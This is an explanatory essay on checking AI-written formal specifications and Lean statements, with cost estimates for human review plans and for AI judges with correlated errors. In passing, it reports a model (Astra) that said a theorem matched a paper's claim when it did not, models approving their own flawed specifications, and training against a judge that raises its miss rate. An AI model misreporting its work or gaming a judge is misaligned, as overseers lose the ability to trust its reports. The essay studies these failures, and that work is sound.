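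Sorting a list of numbers is about as simple as a program-specific task gets. A natural specification is that the output must be in increasing order, with repeats allowed. This leaves out the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Repairing the specification takes more than one attempt, as the input [3, 1, 1] shows:

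| The specification requires | A wrong output that it still accepts |
|---|---|
| Increasing order | [ ] |
| Increasing order and the same length | [0, 0, 0] |
| Increasing order, the same length and the same values | [1, 3, 3] |
| Increasing order, with each value appearing as often as in the input | None |

In Lean, the last version says of a sorting function `f`:

```
∀ l : List ℕ, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f l).Perm l
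```

`Pairwise` requires each number to be no larger than the numbers after it, and `Perm` requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Only [1, 1, 3] satisfies both. The line doesn't mention how the program sorts, so a reviewer who has understood it can reuse it for any sorting method.

The specification still does not cover everything a user might care about. A program that took a century to sort a thousand numbers would satisfy it. If the list contains customers to be sorted by age, the specification also has to state whether customers of the same age must stay in their original order. Some users need this, others don't mind, and many will not have thought about it until asked.

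### Testing AI-written specifications

One can test a specification without reading it by giving it examples of right and wrong behavior, such as the wrong outputs in the table, and seeing which it accepts. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. AI agents had to write a specification for each problem in Verus, a verification tool for the Rust programming language, with one part defining the valid inputs and another the correct outputs.

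Codeforces is a good source of wrong behavior because its contestants try to break each other's programs with difficult inputs, called hacks. A specification should reject invalid hacks, as well as any wrong answer a program gives to a valid one. Verus specifications are logical conditions that can't normally run on examples, so Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus to turn them into executable code. The problems averaged more than 200 test cases each, and a specification had to pass all the tests for its problem.

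The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems. Two other leading models scored 51.1% and 57.8%, and three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Some failures were specifications that did not compile. Newer models would probably do better, as they did on textbook mathematics. But the scores may be too high, because they fell as the researchers added test cases.

Many specifications were too weak, like the first attempts at sorting. When Agarwal and colleagues tested only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 76.6% of the problems. When they added invalid inputs and wrong outputs, the pass rate fell to 57.8%. So for almost one problem in five, the model's specification accepted all the valid inputs and correct outputs tested, but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong output.

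The same model judged its own work poorly, approving 49 of the 191 specifications that compiled but failed a test. When it had written a wrong specification for a problem, it could still usually solve that problem in Python (153 of 187). This shows that a model can solve a problem and still misstate what makes a solution correct. Because the model has probably seen far more Python than Verus, the result doesn't prove that specifications are inherently harder to write than programs.

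Tests can also help an AI system correct a specification while writing it. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports an experiment with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Suppose a test sorts [3, 1, 1] and asserts that the result is [1, 1, 3]. Dafny has to prove this from the sorting function's specification, without using the function's code. If the specification requires only that the result be in increasing order, the proof fails, because an empty list would also satisfy it.

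In that experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications for 110 programs. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) compared them with hand-written solutions and found edge-case faults in only four. Three accepted inputs that they should have excluded, and one guaranteed too much about the output. After the researchers added tests that ought to fail, Claude corrected all four. The success rate is much higher than in the Codeforces experiment, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the agents in that experiment saw only three of the test cases for each problem.

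Another method changes the program instead of the examples. A tool makes a small error in working code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the verifier again. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification may be too weak to rule out the error. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 real-world Dafny programs. A manual check of some of the undetected changes found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. A person has to check these changes because some may leave the program's behavior the same or affect only something users don't care about.

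Both methods can miss a specification that excludes the inputs that matter. A sorting specification that applies only to lists with fewer than zero elements is vacuous, so every program satisfies it. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) uses constructed examples to show that a specification can score perfectly on outputs while excluding every required input. Including valid inputs in the tests, as Agarwal and colleagues did, catches such specifications.

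### Specifications copied from faulty code

An AI system that writes a specification for existing code can read both the written requirement and the program, so it may copy the program's errors into the specification. For example, if the requirement asks for increasing order but the code sorts in decreasing order, the system may write a specification that requires decreasing order. The verifier will then accept the faulty program.

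*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on incorrect programs written in C. In most cases the verifier did not accept the program. When it did, this was more often because the faulty code had misled the model than because the model had written too weak a specification. For GPT-5.5, misleading code accounted for about 82% of these false acceptances. This result calls for some caution because about 42% of GPT-5.5's well-formed specifications were classed as inconclusive.

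This is another case of correlated errors. A specification is useful because it gives a second account of what the program should do, and copying the first account removes that benefit. Writing the specification from the requirement alone, before the code exists, would avoid this problem but would not help if the requirement itself was ambiguous.

### Questions that only the user can answer

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research studies how to turn a user's intent into something a computer can check. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or to drop every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Each reading can be specified precisely, but testing against the request can't show which one the user meant.

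*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a specification as correct if the set of input–output pairs it allows is exactly the set the user intends. A computer can often compare two formal specifications, but it cannot make this comparison because only the user knows the intended set. The definition also assumes that the user has already decided about every case. The person sorting customers by age may have no view about ties, so asking about them would prompt a new decision rather than reveal an existing one. By contrast, the specialists who disagreed about the Navier-Stokes problem at least had exact statements of both versions.

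Examples make such questions easier to answer. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and others developed, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then shows the user a possible result and asks whether it is right. For a request to find the elements that two lists share, the user might see:

- `common([1,2,3],[2,3,4]) == [2,3]`
- `common([1,2,2],[2,2,3]) == [2,2]`

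If a user accepts the top line and rejects the bottom one, they want each shared element only once, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. The user can also mark a result as undefined, and never has to read a formal specification.

In a study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 40% of AI-generated code without TiCoder and 84% with it. The study was small and used benchmark problems. Lahiri also warns that generating many candidate programs becomes expensive for large pieces of code. TiCoder can ask only about differences between its candidates, so if they all handle ties the same way, it will not ask about customers of the same age.

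Users and experts can also approve a specification that is wrong. Lahiri describes one written by GPT-4 for the same shared-elements task, which expert reviewers had labeled "strong". It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. An empty result therefore always satisfied it. An automated method that replaced correct outputs with altered ones found the mistake, and the repair was to require also that every element in both lists be in the result. Across the whole evaluation, the automated checks found three specifications that the experts had mislabeled. (Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it accepts all correct behavior, while Agarwal and colleagues call it sound if it accepts *only* correct behavior, so the word needs care.)

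This suggests a division of work in which software looks for surprising behavior that a specification allows, such as the empty list, and a person decides whether it is acceptable. Most people can judge an example even if they would have missed the problem in a formula.

### What larger projects ask people to read

In November 2026 a team at Google published proofs about the code of Signal, an encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. Other agents then wrote the proofs without supervision, and Lean's kernel checked them against the approved specifications. One of the proven properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages.

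The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of how the processor executes instructions. The argument that a short statement can make a long proof trustworthy still applies, since there is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. But 26,000 lines is more than four times what a reader has to read for the classification of finite simple groups. At the pace of Ilin and Nugent's reviewer, one expert would need about five weeks to review them. Other projects can reuse the description of the processor, but the properties of Signal's protocol need their own review.

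Smaller projects also spend much of their human effort on statements. The company Succinct used Claude to formalize one of its papers in Lean and told the agents never to change a definition or theorem statement without explicit instructions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* estimates that people spent one to two times as long on the formalization as on writing the paper, compared with the usual ten times. Most of that time went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds.

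GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) presents a prototype that would make this the normal way to develop software. A team discusses and approves what a program should do, an AI agent writes the code, and Verus checks a proof that the two match. Tests cover whatever the proof cannot. The project's diagram shows people spending more time on intent and less on reading code, but its time savings are illustrative, not measured.

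### A correct program and a wrong model of the world

In October 1960 an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack after picking up echoes from the rising moon. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith discussed this false alarm in a 1985 essay on the limits of correctness, arguing that every program relies on a model that leaves out most of the world. A proof can establish that the program agrees with a specification written in terms of that model, but not that the model fits the world, because the world is not a formal object. Smith therefore thought it misleading to say that such proofs establish correctness, since they show only that two descriptions are consistent with each other.

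The model can be wrong about the computer as well as about missiles. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had been verified in Lean. The post, at kirancodes.me, reports a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the software that compiled Lean programs need in order to run. The proofs had assumed that this software worked. A passage quoted on jmason.ie (2026) adds that a second bug, which let an attacker make the program unavailable, came from a missing specification. Even so, the fuzzer and Claude had a hard time finding errors in the verified code, so the proofs were clearly useful.

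An AI system asked to model a program may describe a different one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Claude produced essentially the model printed in the original paper on Raft, the method that etcd uses. This model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's actual code. Across leading AI systems, such models scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

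Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, recommend translating code into a formal model with a fixed program instead of a language model, so that correcting a translation error once corrects it everywhere. A check that takes less work is to run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. This can reveal that a model of etcd differs from etcd, but it would not have revealed the problem with the moon, because a radar program and an accurate model of it would have contained the same mistake.

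Smith's argument is right, but it applies to all software, verified or not. Unverified code also relies on a model of the world, usually an unwritten one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review the code, and expects choosing the right specification to become the main difficulty. An explicit specification is often easier to examine than code because it describes what should happen but not how. The sorting specification takes one line, and a reader can find its gaps by thinking of strange outputs.

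Writing a specification also forces people to make decisions that can go unnoticed in code. Tolmach and Klaus describe a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, and what happens if the computer runs out of memory. A specification for the radar might have included the assumption that any large object rising over the horizon is a missile. A reviewer would have had a better chance of spotting the mistake there than in thousands of lines of code, but would still have had to realize that the moon fits that description too.

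## How much reading different review plans require

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a few minutes to review, while the trusted parts of the Signal proofs would take one expert about five weeks. Most formal statements lie between these extremes, and they arrive in batches. To compare ways of reviewing a batch, suppose it holds 100,000 statements and a reader needs ten minutes for each. The error rates below are also assumptions unless a source is named. Ten minutes may be too low, since the project on the NIST library took about 19 minutes of human work per entry.

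### Reading everything

Reading 100,000 statements at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or about nine working years for one person. A large team could finish sooner, but it would have to read statements as fast as AI writes them. *M2F* turned 479 pages into 4,116 Lean declarations in about three weeks. One person would need 17 weeks to read those, so keeping pace with this one system would take six full-time readers.

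The ten minutes also have to cover any new definitions. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that does what Pollack imagined and lists the declarations outside Mathlib that a reader needs. In a project on Fourier series, the list has 5 of the 1,963 declarations behind the main theorem and 105 of the 885 behind a supporting theorem.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechAlign*, used a similar tool on 201 main results from OpenAI's Lean projects. They compared each result with its description in the Lean files. They had not checked these descriptions against the papers, so their review is only preliminary. They looked closely at one paper, which claims that a certain two-dimensional shape exists. The Lean theorem consists of a single name, `MainStatement`, whose meaning depends on 24 of the project's 4,550 declarations. None of the 24 requires the shape to be two-dimensional.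 OpenAI acknowledges this in its notes, but its model Astra, given access to the whole project, reported that the theorem matched the claim.

At ten minutes per declaration, reading the 24 takes four hours and reading all 4,550 takes 19 weeks. If each of the 201 results depended on its own 24 declarations, reading them would take about 800 hours, compared with 34 hours for the theorems alone. A short list like the 24-declaration one might also help an AI reviewer, but Shen and colleagues have not yet tested that.

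### Reading a random sample

Someone who only needs to know the error rate can read far less. If a share p of the statements is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if a reader finds no errors in n random statements, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

If a reader checks 300 statements and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1%, and the reading takes 50 hours. In a collection of 100,000 statements, that could still mean 1,000 wrong ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean statements and 500 hours, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as much reading. If the reader catches only 80% of errors, the limit from 300 clean statements rises to 1.25%.

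Checking a sample is good enough for training data. A prover that learns from 100,000 problems probably loses little if 1,000 of them are wrong, because nobody relies on any particular one. Maintainers of a large library can also use a sample to decide whether to keep a batch or have the AI redo it. They should sample each subject separately, because one subject can have many errors even when the overall error rate is low. Meta's system finished nearly all of its work in real analysis but only 40% in Lie groups, and error rates could vary as widely between subjects.

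Reviewing a random sample of statements cannot establish that a particular famous theorem is stated correctly. Suppose a library contains the classification of finite simple groups, and 300 random statements from the library are all correct. The classification is atypical of the library because it depends on thousands of lines of unusual definitions. Even if it were typical, a mathematician who wants to cite it needs to know whether that specific statement is right, and can judge this much better by reading it than by relying on the library's average accuracy.

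### Sorting with an AI judge

An AI judge can read all 100,000 statements and leave people only the ones it rejects. Let e be the share of statements that are wrong, m the share of wrong statements that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful statements that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share (1 − e)(1 − f) of the batch correctly and a share em by mistake. By Bayes' rule, the faithful share of what it accepts is

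(1 − e)(1 − f) / [(1 − e)(1 − f) + em].

With m and f both at 10%, a batch of 100,000 gives:

| Wrong at the start | Accepted | Faithful share of accepted | Wrong statements accepted | Hours to read the rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26,000 | 69.2% | 8,000 | 12,300 |
| 30% | 66,000 | 95.5% | 3,000 | 5,700 |
| 5% | 86,000 | 99.4% | 500 | 2,300 |
| 1% | 89,200 | 99.9% | 100 | 1,800 |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but a statement it approves is much more likely to be correct when the system that wrote the statements makes few mistakes. Anyone relying on the approvals therefore needs to estimate the system's error rate, which they can do by checking a random sample of its statements. The top row is plausible, since mathematicians rejected 82% of the longer statements that Han and colleagues collected.

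The miss rate may be higher than 10%. Under Zhao and colleagues' strict labels, the one-shot judge missed 36% of inconsistent statements and the structured audit missed 22%. If the judge misses 30%, the number of wrong statements accepted in the 5% row rises from 500 to 1,500.

A judge's record on one kind of material may also not carry over to another. In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran one AI judge on two collections of Lean statements. Its rejections were correct 90.5% of the time for textbook exercises and 51.3% of the time for graduate-level statements. Either harder material or a smaller share of wrong statements to begin with could cause such a drop.

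### Adding more judges

If one judge misses 10% of errors, a second one seems to offer an easy improvement. Two judges with independent errors would both miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%. But *M2F*'s developers worried that models fail on the same statements, and the cost of that is easy to calculate. If each judge misses a share m of the errors and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

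m² + ρm(1 − m).

The correlation ρ is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the judges always fail together. For m = 10% and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%. The second judge then removes 45% of the first one's misses, compared with 90% if the misses were independent.

Researchers have measured such correlations, though mostly on other tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses to a prompt was better. GPT, Claude and Grok judges were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, which is close to the formula's prediction of about 7.4 times for judges that are wrong 8% of the time.

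A standard way to express the loss is the effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation. It estimates how many independent judges would provide as much information about the average error rate. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges are added. Kohli (2026) used it in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for a panel deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

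| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Nine judges from seven model families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better.

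Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Gemini models did with each other, so using judges from different companies did not make their errors more independent. Leading models and small open ones shared very few errors, with a correlation of 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and a panel that included them did no better than a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported that, across several hundred models, more accurate ones tend to agree more often when they are wrong. Better judges will therefore miss fewer errors, but adding a second one may help less.

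Direct evidence about Lean statements is thin. *FormalScience* (2026) reports correlations of 0.28 to 0.37 between two AI judges' verdicts, but these don't show how often the judges make the same mistakes, since two excellent judges would agree on nearly every verdict without sharing any mistakes. *Beyond Compilation* offers a better clue. Across all the systems tested, GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 formal statements, and Gemini accepted all but 17 of those. In the human audit of one system, about 4% of the statements that both judges accepted were wrong. If that rate holds for every system, both judges accepted roughly 55 wrong statements, while Gemini rejected at most 17 wrong statements that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Gemini's second opinion therefore added little, possibly because it misses the same errors as GPT-5.2 or because it is lenient.

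Measuring shared misses properly takes many wrong statements. If 5% of the statements in a batch are wrong, a person has to read about 2,000 of them to find 100 errors on which to compare the judges. That takes 333 hours. Planting errors in correct statements is much quicker.

A different kind of check can help more than another language model. Che and colleagues used software to search 1,527 Lean statements for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, and it flagged 47. The human labels disagreed with it on only two of these, and both are false when n = 0. The AI judge had accepted seven of the 47, including those two. But the software caught only about 5% of the unfaithful statements, because most were true and consistent but about the wrong thing.

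### Retrying until the judge accepts

An AI system can retry a rejected statement until the judge accepts it, instead of leaving it for a person. This can change the share of accepted statements that are faithful, because some statements are harder than others and the retries go mostly to the hard ones. If every statement were equally hard, the share would stay the same.

Suppose half the statements are easy, so that 10% of attempts at them are wrong, and half are hard, so that 90% are wrong. The judge again makes each kind of mistake 10% of the time. With one attempt each, it accepts 50,000 of the 100,000 statements, and 10% of those are wrong. If the system keeps trying until the judge has accepted a version of every statement, 26% are wrong. The share rises because the judge accepts most easy statements on the first attempt, so most retries are for hard ones. Half of the accepted versions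 of hard statements are wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming, where models wrote solutions until one passed a limited set of tests. Problems that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and their passing solutions were more often wrong. When wrong solutions were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

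*Beyond Compilation* reports similar evidence for Lean, where the agent could keep revising its statement until it compiled. Runs of one or two steps produced a statement that the AI judges accepted 82.9% of the time, compared with 11.5% for runs of 19 to 24 steps. The number of steps is therefore a useful guide to which statements a person should read first, and recording it takes no extra work.

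Training a system to satisfy the judge is riskier still, because it can raise the miss rate m itself. If 5% of statements are wrong at the start and m rises from 10% to 50%, the share of accepted statements that are wrong rises from 0.6% to 2.8%. The judge's verdicts would not reveal the change, but a person who reads a random sample of the *accepted* statements would notice it. Reading 300 of them takes 50 hours.

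### Reading shared definitions first

So far, each statement has counted separately, but theorems in a library share definitions. Suppose a theorem rests on 100 definitions, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 95% would require an error rate of about 1 in 2,000 per definition. A wrong definition doesn't always spoil a theorem that uses it, since the mistake may concern a case that never comes up, but a 1% error rate is still poor for definitions, even though it sounds excellent for separate exercises.

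Sharing definitions also reduces the reading needed to fix the problem. Suppose the library has 1,000 such definitions and each theorem uses 100 of them. One person can read all 1,000 in 167 hours. If that person catches nine errors in ten, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the share of theorems with no wrong definition rises from 37% to 90%. In the same time, that person could read only 1,000 of the 100,000 theorems.

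Reviewers should start with the definitions that the most statements depend on. If a definition has a 1% chance of being wrong and 2,000 theorems use it, reading it protects 20 theorems on average. Reading one theorem with a 5% chance of being wrong takes the same ten minutes but protects only 0.05 theorems on average, which is 400 times fewer.

A useful ranking would count only uses in statements and definitions, including those Lean adds automatically. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, mapped 8.4 million links between the library's 308,129 declarations. One of the most used, with 69,580 uses, is the fact that everything equals itself, which hardly needs review. Almost 44% of the links come only from proofs, where a mistake cannot change what a theorem means. Lean adds about three-quarters of the links automatically, so a text search would miss them.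 Among mathematical objects, Li and colleagues found that the real numbers, topological spaces and categories are heavily used.

Definitions also change after people have reviewed them. Che and colleagues imagined that someone had approved all 12,898 theorems in a set of Mathlib files, then followed 229 real edits to those files. Their tool reopened 118 approvals because the statement or a definition it depends on had changed in a way that Lean could not confirm as harmless. In 78 of those cases, the text of the theorem had not changed, so a reviewer comparing its old and new versions would have seen no difference. Rereading the 118 theorems takes about 20 hours, whereas rereading every theorem in an edited file would take 2,150 hours.

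### Hours against remaining errors

The table compares the plans for 100,000 separate statements, of which 5,000 are wrong. It assumes that a person misses 10% of errors and never rejects a correct statement, and that an AI judge misses 10% of errors and rejects 10% of correct statements. The two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Plan | Human hours | Statements kept | Wrong ones among them |
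|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything unread | 0 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Read a random 300 | 50 | About 100,000 | About 5,000, but the rate is known |
| Discard what one AI judge rejects | 0 | 86,000 | 500 |
| Discard what either of two AI judges rejects | 0 | 81,500 | 275 |
| Have a person read what one AI judge rejects | 2,300 | 95,950 | 950 |
| Have a person read everything | 16,700 | 95,500 | 500 |

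Discarding statements takes little reading and leaves few errors, but it loses 9,500 correct statements with one judge and nearly 13,800 with two. That loss is acceptable for training data, where more problems are easy to generate. In a textbook, however, a discarded theorem leaves a gap, and later proofs may depend on that theorem.

A person who reads the judge's rejections recovers the correct statements among them, but also lets 450 wrong ones back in by overlooking errors the judge had caught. Reading everything removes 450 more errors than reading only the rejections, but takes about 14,300 more hours, or 32 hours per additional error. Few projects would spend that long on ordinary lemmas, though it is little time for a theorem that hundreds of papers will cite.

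A team with 500 hours to review a whole library could spend 167 on the 1,000 most widely used definitions and 50 on a random sample of the statements the AI judge accepted. The remaining 283 hours would cover about 1,700 theorems, starting with those people are most likely to cite by name.
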